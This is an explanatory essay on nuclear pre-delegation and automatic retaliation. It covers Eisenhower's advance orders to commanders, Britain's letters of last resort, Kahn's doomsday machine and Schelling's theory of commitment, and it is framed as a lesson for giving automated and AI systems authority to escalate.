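# Pre-delegated and automatic nuclear retaliation, and what it teaches about giving AI systems authority to escalate

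## The problem that pre-delegation was meant to solve

In nuclear pre-delegation, a national leader authorizes a subordinate in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. President Dwight Eisenhower approved the first American orders of this kind in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation if its leadership was destroyed. Both allowed a nuclear response without a new decision by national leaders. Governments now face a related choice about whether to let artificial intelligence (AI) systems fire, counterattack or raise an alert level on their own.

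Pre-delegation was meant for a situation in which a commander sees signs of attack but cannot get a decision from the president. The signs may be radar tracks or explosions at the commander's own bases. The president may be dead, out of radio contact, or on the line but undecided. If the commander waits, the next missiles may destroy the weapons on the ground, but if the commander fires, one officer will have begun or widened a nuclear war. Feaver and Geers call this a "use them or lose them" scenario in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 chapter comparing nuclear with cyber command. They point out that an illness or a natural disaster could also make a president unavailable at the wrong moment.

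### Decapitation and the demands on command

A decapitation attack kills or cuts off the leaders who could order retaliation. It appeals to an attacker because destroying every silo, bomber and submarine is close to impossible, but forces that receive no orders may never fire. In *The Three-Body Problem*, Edelman (2026), a former US under secretary of defense, writes that decapitation is probably the only imaginable route to decisive victory in a nuclear war.

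American studies repeatedly found that a Soviet strike on the command system might work. Early in 1961, a Pentagon evaluation group briefed Defense Secretary Robert McNamara on the system's weakness. Edelman recounts the group's estimate that 35 Soviet missiles aimed at 14 installations had at least a 90 percent chance of destroying the entire political and military higher command of the strategic nuclear forces. In 1978, the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, concluded that a president caught in Washington could command the forces until the attack killed him or try to escape, "but not both." That finding appears in a secret history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which Burr (2012) published with a commentary in *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack*. According to other analyses in the same history, high-altitude nuclear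 bursts could paralyze communications and cut the warning of an attack to seven minutes.

These were worst cases, drawn up by people whose job was to look for them. Burr raises the possibility that they exaggerated Soviet abilities, since little is known about Moscow's actual targeting plans and the Soviet missile submarines in the Atlantic were themselves vulnerable to the American forces hunting them. Edelman argues that Russian and Chinese anti-satellite and orbital weapons have revived the danger, and cites a 2025 article by James Acton as a much more sanguine view. But a government does not need proof that a decapitation strike would succeed before it starts planning for its leaders' deaths. Soviet leaders had much the same fear about their own command system.

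One remedy is to make the weapons easier to fire, but that can also make unauthorized use easier. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a government orders nuclear weapons into use or holds them back. It must ensure that the weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use, and that nobody ever uses them without a valid order. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes meeting both demands as a strict requirement on the American system today. Many measures that serve one demand weaken the other, a problem known as the always/never dilemma. A lock that stops a rogue crew will also stop a loyal crew whose code never arrived, and a spare command post with its own codes is one more place where an unauthorized launch could begin.

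Feaver and Geers add a third demand, civilian control, which political leaders wanted to be far tighter for nuclear weapons than for any others. The "never" demand can be met without it. A general who fires in exact accordance with standing orders has authorization, even though no elected official has made a decision about that particular war. Feaver and Geers also suggest that an officer may want to use nuclear weapons to protect forces or territory, while a civilian leader might accept the loss of some forces to keep the conflict from growing.

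### Threats and first strikes

Command arrangements also affect what an enemy does before any attack. A threat is credible if its target believes the other side may carry it out. If the only person who can order retaliation is likely to die in the first minutes of an attack, the threat to retaliate is less credible, however many missiles the country has.

Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. In *Strategic Command and Control*, Blair concluded that the vulnerability of the American command system during the Cold War both ruled out effective retaliation and invited a Soviet first strike. A vulnerable command system can also tempt its own side to strike first. The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* reconstructs the advice a president might have heard in a hallway, that retaliation by a damaged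 command would be much less effective than a first strike, which might, with luck, paralyze the other side's command. By this reasoning, attacking first offers the only chance of national survival, even if a poor one. Each government then has to worry that the other has reasoned the same way.

Advance orders make killing the president much less useful to an attacker who expects the generals to fire afterward. But they also give a rival in a crisis several people to worry about, any of whom could misread a radar screen and start a nuclear war. The deterrent benefit depends on the rival knowing about the orders. Feaver and Geers note that a government can strengthen deterrence by revealing some of its policy, but revealing too much helps the enemy work out how to defeat it.

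### Four arrangements

Pre-delegation is one of four arrangements, often confused with one another, for responding when time is short or the leader is gone. The leader decides beforehand what a commander may do, and the commander judges whether the stated conditions have arisen. The presidency does not change hands. Feaver and Geers see several advantages. The action remains legal because the instructions stand in for the order the president would presumably have given. The president can make the terms as narrow as he likes and can take control back once communications return. Pre-delegation also costs almost nothing, whereas a communications network able to survive every possible attack would be ruinously expensive. But the terms are hard to write, because somebody has to decide how far down the chain of command the authority goes and how much room for interpretation to leave, for a situation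 that nobody can picture very well. Returning control to a civilian in the middle of a fast-moving war may also be much harder than the people writing the terms assume.

Succession moves the whole office to another person, who then makes a new decision. In the United States the line runs from the vice president to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the cabinet. An attack on Washington could kill many of them together, and Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful would be ready to manage a nuclear war. A military version, devolution, would pass command from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the highest-ranking officers. It has a weaker legal basis, and it could produce several "presidents" at once if an official who had been out of contact regained it.

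Launch on warning means launching after sensors report an attack but before its warheads land. The leader is still alive and in charge, but has to decide quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, missiles from Russian territory could arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the American coast in perhaps half that. Detecting and assessing the attack, holding a conference call and carrying out the launch must all fit within that time, which by some estimates leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide. Critics fear a false alarm. Defenders reply that the president can always choose to wait, and that having both a prompt and a delayed option strengthens deterrence.

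The critics' worry had some official support. In 1970, according to Burr, a Pentagon review panel thought it possible that no president could be sure an attack was in progress until nuclear explosions were confirmed. Launch on warning is also a poor answer to decapitation, because it requires a living president and working communications. A 1981 study by the Joint Chiefs found a low chance of carrying out such a launch if an enemy's opening strikes damaged the command system.

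In an automatic response, a machine starts the action when preset conditions are met, with no further human decision. A commander with advance orders can still disbelieve a radar report, telephone another base or hesitate, while a machine can do such things only if its designers thought to build them in. Critics of pre-delegation nevertheless feared that it would amount to an automatic response, a worry that Feaver and Geers compare to the interlocking mobilizations of 1914.

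### The British letters

Britain puts a decision of this kind in writing. Each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed Britain and killed everyone in authority. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* described the task in July 2026, as the country changed prime ministers again. According to Forces News, the letter is kept on board in a safe inside another safe.

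Gower, a rear admiral who had commanded two submarines and later handled nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, calls the letter a dormant directive in *United Kingdom* (2019). A captain may open it only after a long, multi-stage process to establish whether a devastating strike has taken place. The crew listens for radio transmissions as one of the checks, according to The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews*. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

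So the public knows that the letters exist but very little about their contents. Published lists of the options differ slightly. The Guardian's 2016 list had four: retaliate, go to Australia, accept American command, or use your own judgment. The Forces News list includes an order not to retaliate. *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (tompashby, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence said in July 2026 that it had no documents on the options. One former prime minister, James Callaghan, did discuss his thinking, and according to the Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics*, he reluctantly favored firing as an absolute last resort.

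The options differ in how much they delegate. If the letter orders retaliation, the prime minister has already made the choice, and the captain judges only whether the condition for it has been met. If it tells the captain to use his own judgment, he must decide whether to launch a nuclear strike. An enemy cannot know which option the prime minister chose, and Gower argues that this uncertainty deters an attack whichever it was. The uncertainty also deals with the problem of how much to reveal.

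The captain has much more time than a bomber commander on a known airfield because his submarine is hidden in the deep ocean. In peacetime, its missiles are at several days' notice to fire. The British system also allows for succession, since a prime minister in a crisis may name deputies who can make the nuclear decision after his or her death. The letters are for use if the deputies are also dead or cannot get an order through.

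### Permission and ability

According to the UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, only the prime minister can authorize the use of British nuclear weapons. This legal authority is separate from the physical ability to fire them. Many American weapons have a permissive action link, a lock that prevents the weapon from being armed without a code held elsewhere. Gower explains that British submarines have no such locks because the weapons are meant to be usable as a last resort, and London could not send a code if it had been destroyed. He deduces that each submarine sails with all the information it needs for a launch, which leaves the means of firing with the crew.

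Pre-delegation has to give a commander both the authority and the ability to launch. A general with a signed authorization can't use a locked weapon once communications are cut, so he must also hold whatever codes and authentication his subordinates will demand. Feaver and Geers conclude that such a commander must be able to make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone below him. The safeguard against such a launch is then his integrity. They judge that pre-delegation favors "always" at the expense of both "never" and civilian control, a risk they call tolerable only if commanders honor the terms. If a president cancels the authorization on paper, the commander still has the ability to launch until somebody changes the codes or fits the locks.

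### People and machines

When a machine takes part in the decision, the usual safeguard is a human in the loop, so the machine cannot act until a person approves. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear command and control*, a senior US defense official told The Washington Post in February 2026 that this remained policy for every decision on whether to use nuclear weapons. A weaker safeguard, often called a human on the loop, lets the machine act by itself unless a person interrupts it.

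The two forms lead to different outcomes when the supervisor does nothing because he is dead, cut off or undecided, as in the case of the unreachable president. A machine that needs approval stays idle, while one that only permits interruption goes ahead. The stronger form therefore leans toward "never" and the weaker toward "always," although an official could describe either as human oversight. Even the stronger form may give the supervisor little control if he has seconds to answer and sees only the machine's own summary of the evidence.

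Any arrangement of this kind raises three questions: who or what judges that the condition has been met, on what evidence, and whether anyone can stop or undo the action. On a British submarine, the captain judges, and much of his evidence is the absence of expected radio traffic. He and his crew can stop at any point before the launch, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile. A bomber can turn back if an order reaches it in time. A government can cancel a heightened alert, though by then its adversary may have raised its own.

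## Eisenhower's advance orders to commanders, 1953 to 1960

When Eisenhower took office in January 1953, American policy reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. The National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on foreign and military policy, had adopted that rule in 1948. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) notes that the Pentagon reaffirmed it as recently as 2024. The rule's defenders usually cite the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Because the rule rests largely on policy tradition, a president could make exceptions to it, and Eisenhower did so from 1956.

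At least one of his generals, Curtis LeMay, thought he already had an exception. LeMay ran Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the long-range bombers. In 1950 he argued that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington, and Feaver and Geers report that he later believed he had gained this authority in practice. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. Nothing in the released parts of Eisenhower's orders allowed a commander to strike first.

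### Air defense

The first written exception was for shooting down bombers. In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised Eisenhower to make nuclear warheads the main armament of American air defense. Antiaircraft weapons often missed fast, high-flying planes, and a nuclear blast could destroy one without a direct hit. The panel doubted that anyone could get the president's permission in the short, hectic period after radar picked up the bombers, so it called for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads." These details come from *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that obtains and publishes declassified documents.

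The panel saw little danger to people on the ground. It estimated that all the air defense weapons together would release about as much energy as a single strategic bomb. To make the case that the danger was small, the Air Force had an interceptor set off a nuclear rocket in July 1957, 18,000 feet above five officers who had volunteered to stand underneath. By 1961 air defense weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

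In March 1956, after a memorandum from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, Eisenhower approved a sentence added to the National Security Council's basic security policy. The President and the Bomb's *NSC 5602/1 Basic National Security Policy* records that the sentence gave the president the power to determine any authorization "given in advance." On April 18 he signed the air defense authorization. Detailed rules for the interceptor crews followed in December.

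Officials meant to keep the advance orders secret, but in September 1957 General Earle Partridge, head of the Continental Air Defense Command, told *U.S. News & World Report* that he could use any weapon he had against a hostile aircraft without asking anybody. Few people noticed until *The New York Times* cited the interview a year later, and the Pentagon then tightened its ban on discussing the subject. By that time the Soviets could have learned of the air defense authority from the magazine.

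### The authorization of May 22, 1957

The National Security Archive reports that Eisenhower considered it much less serious to delegate the use of nuclear weapons against military targets far from civilians. But in early 1957 the State and Defense Departments were drafting a far broader authorization. Wellerstein (2020), in *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)*, describes a February version that would have applied to a hostile attack nearly anywhere. It would have let a commander use nuclear weapons if he could not get a decision from the president or judged that there was no time for one.

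The State Department had doubts, but its senior planners were persuaded. On May 15, Smith and Bowie (1957) recommended in *Use of Nuclear Weapons* that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles accept advance authority for the SAC commander to use nuclear weapons if a nuclear attack cut communications with the president. Eisenhower approved the new authorization a week later.

The NSC's executive secretary, James Lay, later explained to Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's national security adviser, how it compared with the 1956 order. According to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, it added defense against attack by sea, defense of American forces abroad and in international waters against Soviet or Chinese attack, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. None of this would take effect until the Pentagon had written implementing instructions, the State Department had agreed to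 them and Eisenhower had approved them.

The drafting took almost two years. In June 1958, 13 months after the authorization, Eisenhower discussed the draft with the State and Defense Departments, which still had two issues to settle. He then asked for further changes. He approved a text early in 1959, subject to revision, and the dates on it run from January 28, 1959 to May 12, 1960. Late in 1959 he also approved separate orders from the Joint Chiefs to the commanders of SAC, the Atlantic Command and the European Command.

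### Who could act, and when

The orders called officers with this power Authorizing Commanders. The three commanders just named were among them, and Eisenhower expected only six or seven top officers to read the instructions. The 1957 authorization allowed the power to be delegated further, "where necessary and appropriate," to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, such as the Seventh Army in Europe, but no lower. In September 1958 Eisenhower added a requirement that he specifically approve any extension to that level. For retaliation, he wanted to choose the commanders himself rather than leave the choice to the Defense Department.

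A commander could act only when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" waiting for the president or a successor to decide. Eisenhower added the word "clearly" after spending an hour and a half on the draft with Gray, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray*. The addition raised the standard, but the commander still decided whether the situation met it. A commander overseas could act if he concluded that an attack was moving too fast for a telephone call, even if the president was alive and reachable in Washington.

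If Soviet strategic forces attacked the United States or American forces abroad, the commander also had to "make every effort" to consult the president or a successor, so far as this was "consistent with the preservation of his command." This qualification allowed a commander who expected to lose his forces within minutes to stop trying. Under the February 1957 draft, he had to report any use of nuclear weapons to the president immediately.

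The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* shows that the authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president or someone empowered to act for him. Each commander also had to make sure that he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation." The president could stop further strikes once he was back in touch, but by then the first weapons might already have exploded.

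### Which attacks counted

Lay quoted the 1958 draft, which defined an "attack" as a major assault that posed "an immediate and vital military threat" either to the United States or to major American forces. The word "major" was there to keep border clashes and stray shots from starting a nuclear war. According to the National Security Archive (2001), commanders overseas had to judge whether Soviet or Chinese forces had struck major American forces "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective." An officer under fire would have had to judge the enemy's purpose as well as the scale of the attack.

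*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) gives examples from the instructions, including a missile launched at the United States by a submarine; a missile, bomber or strafing attack on a major American force; and a major assault on foreign territory that such a force occupied. The drafters had wanted to include a submarine that tried to enter a large American harbor submerged, but Eisenhower emphatically refused. He said the Navy had other ways of dealing with a submarine, and he compared the case to American planes flying over the Caspian Sea, apparently meaning that his own side committed similar intrusions. The draft also let a commander assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese. Lay pointed out that in a Middle Eastern conflict it might belong to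 somebody else.

At a White House conference on December 19, 1958, Eisenhower asked whether the orders covered non-nuclear attacks on forces abroad. Gray answered that they applied to any attack, nuclear or non-nuclear, that threatened to destroy American forces overseas, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. Burr gives the example of the Soviet alliance's armies suddenly moving into West Germany and overwhelming the American troops there with tanks and artillery. In that case, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

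Eisenhower was uneasy about this. He asked whether, if an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his ships. He also recalled the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese planes sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want turned into a major war. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, assured him that the paper set out only principles and that the separate orders to each commander would deal with such cases. Eisenhower let the subject pass but kept the paper for further study instead of signing it.

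### Limits on targets

The limits were tightest for attacks on American forces overseas. The August 1958 draft allowed the use of nuclear weapons against all elements of an attacking force, including those inside Soviet or Chinese territory. Lay warned that with long-range weapons, such a defense might amount to retaliation. Eisenhower shared this worry, and in September he told Gray that he did not want to authorize a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union in response to an attack on forces abroad unless that attack also involved or threatened the continental United States.

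By December the officials had agreed that a commander could pursue attackers into the Soviet Union only if the United States was also under attack, but could pursue them into any other territory. When Eisenhower asked, Quarles confirmed that the limit did not apply to China. Eisenhower thought American forces might hit Chinese bases that threatened them, but would not go so far as to hit the city of Chungking with big weapons. Gray said any response would be only large enough to remove the local threat.

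The boundary could have kept a battle in Germany from leading automatically to an attack on Moscow. Its success would also have depended on the Soviet government, which had publicly rejected limited nuclear war. Soviet leaders did not know the boundary existed, and a commander who had just used nuclear weapons against their army would have had little chance to explain it.

### Proof of an attack on the United States

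Retaliation against the Soviet Union itself raised a different problem, because a commander thousands of miles away had to know that the United States had really been attacked. The draft Gray brought in September 1958 gave the commander no way to authenticate the news, and Eisenhower would not accept it. He recalled Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners took for a real news report, and spoke at length about nuclear strikes launched on false or misleading information. He wanted it to be "very clear" that the commander in fact knew of the attack.

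Under its orders, SAC was to retaliate only on the president's command unless communication between him and the Defense Department had become impossible. A separate passage covered a commander who could not reach the Joint Chiefs either, and it applied only if prescribed procedures had authenticated the attack.

The Atlantic commander had to prepare every possible means of communication in advance. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* shows that he could assume an attack on the United States had occurred only after he had established that communications were impossible. Silence therefore counted as evidence of an attack, as it does for a British submarine captain, although a technical breakdown could also cause it. The government has withheld the words just before this passage, so the commander may have needed other evidence as well. He also had to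 warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached the target area, which left some time to correct a mistake.

### Dulles and the allies

Dulles was more worried about allied governments. Before a conference with Eisenhower on June 27, 1958, his department had objected that keeping control in the president's hands was a great political advantage. Dulles did not press that objection, but he told the meeting that the instructions were bound to leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. He had good reason to worry, because many of the weapons were on foreign bases, and host governments would have learned from a leak that an American general could start a nuclear war from their territory without asking them or his own president.

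Eisenhower had mixed feelings about delegation at this meeting. He said that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out," but conceded that a fast response might require "greater delegation." In the notes that Feaver and Geers quote, he also talked about Napoleon and Clausewitz, the weakness of coalitions, and the need to expect that civil authorities would seek control. To guard against leaks, he would require each of the six or seven commanders to certify that they had shown the instructions to no one else.

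The allies gained some protection on paper, because commanders could not defend American forces on foreign soil in a way that violated an existing or future agreement with the host country. But Eisenhower also directed the State Department to review those agreements and, as Dulles saw fit, to seek changes in any that kept American forces from defending themselves. Another clause in the 1957 authorization had required "the consent of the country sovereign over the territory involved," which the new draft replaced with "applicable agreements or understandings, if any." Lay noticed that consent would now depend on whether an agreement called for it, and Eisenhower saw no problem with the change.

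The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* therefore makes both the defense of American forces and retaliation from friendly territory subject to such agreements, "if any."

### The letter to Gates

Eisenhower was still worried about the wording on November 2, 1959, when he wrote to Thomas Gates, who had succeeded Quarles as deputy secretary of defense. He told Gates that he had written parts of the instructions himself and wanted no language that might seem to be "giving license" to the Pentagon or the commanders. He also asked to approve any supplementary guidance on how commanders should seek the government's consent.

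He then asked Gates to find a way to brief the commanders so that they were "of one mind as to the letter and the spirit" of the instructions. Eisenhower evidently did not think the text was enough on its own, even after more than a year of editing. He was relying on a shared understanding among a handful of officers, and their successors would need the same briefing.

### What the government released

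The public learned of the broader orders slowly. In November 1977 Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst who had leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War, told a news conference that Eisenhower had delegated nuclear authority and that some officers as low as major had held it (NZPA, *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*). Ellsberg was right about Eisenhower, but the released instructions do not support his claim about majors. They put the lowest level at officers who commanded whole armies, fleets or air forces, though practice in the field may have been looser than the text. According to Burr, the first published reference to the instructions may have been a 1983 article by the historian David Rosenberg.

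Researchers began asking for the documents in 1989, and the National Security Archive filed its own request in 1993. The Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) describes the first batch, which appeared in March 1998 with heavy cuts. Later that year a government appeals panel released the complete 1957 authorization. In the same round of decisions, the panel overruled the Pentagon and other agencies on 81 of 96 documents, which suggests that much of the secrecy had little to do with current security. The panel released most of the 23-page implementing instructions on April 4, 2001, and the Archive published them that May.

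Parts of the documents are still secret. According to Burr, the Pentagon's representative on the panel apparently objected that some of the text related to war plans still in effect. Quarles had promised that the Joint Chiefs' orders to individual commanders would settle Eisenhower's torpedo question, but whole pages of those orders are missing, including three from SAC's. The sentence on what SAC should do if the president was out of contact breaks off after "In such circumstances."

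A White House summary from 1964, when Lyndon Johnson renewed the orders with few changes, outlines them. The SAC commander had instructions to order an attack on Soviet territory if Soviet strategic forces had struck the United States and he could not reach the president. It is still unclear how these instructions fitted with the first unified nuclear war plan, drawn up in 1960, which called for a massive nuclear opening attack. If SAC had no smaller option ready, careful language about retaliation would have made little difference to the number of weapons used.

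### Why Eisenhower accepted the risk

The orders were inexpensive and lawful, and a strike on Washington could not cancel them. Feaver and Geers point out that governments had always worked this way when commanders were out of reach. Before long-distance communications, a naval captain sailed with written orders for the situations his superiors could foresee. The legal basis was imperfect, however, because presidents are supposed to publish delegations of authority in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and none ever did so for nuclear weapons.

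Feaver and Geers also think pre-delegation is much easier to justify for defensive weapons than for offensive ones. Air defense missiles are useful for only a few minutes, and most would explode over the United States and Canada. A bomb on enemy territory puts far more pressure on the other side to escalate. By that standard, the 1956 air defense order was the easiest to justify, and the authority to answer a conventional attack in Europe with nuclear weapons was much harder to justify.

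The main objection was that the safeguards depended on the integrity of a commander who could make an unauthorized order look valid. Eisenhower's edits specified when the commander was allowed to act, but did not physically prevent him from acting at other times. Secrecy made this worse because, if only six or seven officers had read the instructions, a bomber wing that received a launch order could not check whether the situation met their conditions.

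At the December 1958 conference, just before discussing the instructions, Eisenhower also approved a plan to disperse more nuclear weapons to forces in the field. He said he had a feeling of "increasing lack of control." General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed that dispersal reduced control but said weapons stored elsewhere might not arrive in time.

The political scientist Peter Roman, who called the policy "Ike's Hair Trigger," asked why civilian leaders "willingly reduced their control on such a critical area." Burr answers that Eisenhower had great confidence in his senior commanders and did not believe that Soviet leaders would choose their own destruction. The second belief is a weak reason for accepting the risk, because if the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack, the orders were less likely to be needed and a larger share of the remaining danger came from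 mistakes.

Deterrence does not explain much either, since Eisenhower did all he could to keep the orders secret. The orders gave him a response that would still work if deterrence failed.

Eisenhower may also have written the orders partly to restrain his generals. The National Security Archive argues that presidents issued such orders in part to reduce the danger of a catastrophic nuclear exchange, and the ban on automatically attacking Soviet territory supports that view. A written rule that a SAC commander must first confirm a nuclear attack on the United States took away freedom that a commander who thought like LeMay believed he had.

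That explanation does not work for the clause on conventional attacks overseas, which gave commanders formal authority to start nuclear war that they would not otherwise have had. Fear of decapitation does not explain it either, because an invasion of West Germany could have left the president alive and reachable by telephone. The most likely reason is that American and NATO plans already called for early use of nuclear weapons in a major European war. Eisenhower may have felt that he gave up little by letting a general make a decision he expected to make himself. But that assumed the general would judge the situation correctly, and Eisenhower's own questions about torpedoes and gunboats show that he was far from sure of this.

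## Theories of automatic retaliation and credible threats, 1960 to 1966

Eisenhower's orders were meant for cases where the president could not respond, so they did not address a president who could respond but was unwilling to fire. Suppose the Soviet army overruns West Germany and the president is able to give orders. If he orders a full nuclear strike, he can expect the Soviet Union to destroy the United States in return, which gives him a strong reason to hold back. Soviet leaders can work this out beforehand and may then doubt his threat to retaliate, even if he made it sincerely.

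Some threats, such as a threat to defend one's own country, don't have this weakness. In "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted them with promises to fight for another country. When Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, Schelling wrote, nobody supposed he had recalculated whether it was worth it. But Schelling had heard Frenchmen doubt that American missiles would strike Russia for the sake of France. He thought Soviet leaders would expect Washington to reconsider at the last moment and give them "one more chance," as his children put it.

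Strategists of the period proposed two main ways to make a threat of retaliation credible. A government could arrange in advance to have no choice but to retaliate, or it could create a risk of war that neither side fully controlled.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described an extreme way to remove human choice from retaliation. In *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards*, Kahn (1960) imagined a device costing perhaps $10 billion that could destroy the earth. Its builders would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer that received signals from thousands of sensors around the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American territory, the computer would set the device off without needing a decision from a president, who might lose his nerve.

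Kahn then wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. He judged that the doomsday machine would probably beat every existing or proposed weapon on the first five of these properties. An enemy could hardly disable it, because the radio signal to fire would travel faster than the blast wave. It was also simple enough for anyone to understand, and neither pity nor enemy threats could stop it from retaliating.

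Kahn rated the machine surprisingly high for safety from accidents. He thought the risk of a mistaken firing, though still unacceptable, would be lower than with hundreds of missiles and bombers scattered over land and sea, because a machine with very few buttons has few places where something can go wrong, and its designers could guard each of them. But he set aside "coding errors" in passing, even though he called them an important technical consideration. A program that nobody can test against a real nuclear attack may have faults, however few buttons the machine has.

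Kahn objected that if deterrence failed for any reason, the machine would kill too many people, and kill them "too automatically," because no one could intervene to control it. Replacing the computer with a switch held by leaders did not make the idea acceptable to him, since he thought neither the United States nor its allies would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. He expected most decision-makers to prefer a large risk of surprise attack, or even accommodation to the point of surrender.

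Kahn also described a more ambitious version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, meant to deter provocations short of an all-out attack. Its owners would keep the computer informed about world affairs and publish a "Soviet Criminal Code" of forbidden acts, any of which would cause the machine to destroy the world. He expected the Soviets to rush out their own machine and code. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since each would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a doomsday machine. Even with a single code, nobody could write rules clear enough for every case, and the first disagreement over what a rule meant would end the world. Eisenhower's question about the torpedoes had raised the same difficulty, but he could leave the answer to an admiral, while the designers of Kahn's machine would have had to settle it in advance.

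Kahn used the doomsday machine to criticize existing policy. He complained that American strategy was coming close to a "Suicide Pact," in which each side stood ready to destroy the other and neither protected its own people. In *On Thermonuclear War*, his book of the same year, he called this the Homicide Pact Machine (excerpted in Air Force Magazine as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, 2014). A briefing that covered only the first five properties would make the doomsday machine look like the best weapon available. Kahn concluded that some of the weapons then under discussion were also unacceptable, that people were judging weapons by the wrong standard, or, very likely, both.

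In two years of briefings, Kahn found that nearly all military officers and senior civilians rejected the doomsday machine. The few people it attracted were mostly scientists and engineers, who he thought had focused on making deterrence as effective as possible and ignored everything else. Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst, recalls that Kahn was sure in 1961 that neither superpower had built such a system or would build one. Kahn was less confident about other countries over the following decades. He thought a desperate or ambitious government might want the machine so that it could attack its neighbors without much fear of a nuclear response.

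### Giving up the choice

Commitment in Schelling's sense means giving up options so that an adversary no longer expects you to use them. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight if the enemy keeps coming, so the enemy has to decide whether a battle is worth it. Schelling borrowed the legal idea of the "last clear chance," under which courts hold a driver responsible for a collision if he was the last person able to avoid it. In a confrontation that both sides want to survive, the advantage often goes to the side that has left the other with the last chance to avoid disaster.

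The popular illustration was the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Russell had used it in *Common sense and nuclear warfare* to mock the brinkmanship of both blocs. Kahn took it more seriously and used it to explain what he called the rationality of irrationality. If a driver can convince his opponent that he has made himself unable to turn, the opponent has to turn instead. It can therefore make sense to make the commitment, even though it would make no sense to carry it out once the opponent had failed to turn.

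Governments made some use of the idea. About 7,000 American soldiers were stationed in West Berlin, far too few to stop the Soviet army. Schelling wrote that they could die in a way that would leave Washington unable to let the matter drop. This commitment worked by changing what a living president could bear to do, and it required no machine or advance order to fire.

Other leaders tried to get the same effect with words. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959 that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically," and his colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. The French general Pierre Gallois admired the performance. Schelling accepted that it might frighten someone, but thought a country spending $50 billion a year on defense should have something better to rely on than guesses about a president's temper.

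Delegation could serve the same purpose. Schelling thought that proposals during the 1964 presidential campaign to give nuclear authority to field commanders partly reflected a wish to replace civilian hesitation with military boldness, "or at least to make it look that way to the enemy." Eisenhower had accepted pre-delegation for a different reason. He wanted a response to be possible even if he were killed, and he kept the arrangement secret. To make a threat more credible through delegation, a government has to publicize the arrangement, and the enemy has to believe that the generals are more willing to fire than the president.

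Schelling also found governments that had tried to bind themselves by law. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilize after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. A Swiss order of 1940 told soldiers to regard any announcement of surrender as enemy propaganda. Some French commentators wanted a legal arrangement to put their country's nuclear force beyond civilian control. Schelling thought such rules might add to deterrence but could be "quite dangerous." The Norwegian rule protects a country against a forged surrender, but it also stops the real government from ending a war. With conventional forces, ignoring a genuine order to stop might prolong the fighting by a few days. A nuclear commander under the same rule could ignore a genuine order to hold fire.

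### Leaving something to chance

A threat of certain mutual destruction is hard to believe, and a vague threat is not much more credible. If a president says only that he may retaliate, he still has the choice, and the adversary can guess what he will choose. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) proposed that the threatener instead take a step that creates some chance of war, without being able to fully control whether war follows. This threat can be credible even if the adversary doubts that anyone would choose to destroy their own country, because he only has to believe that war might start without anyone choosing it.

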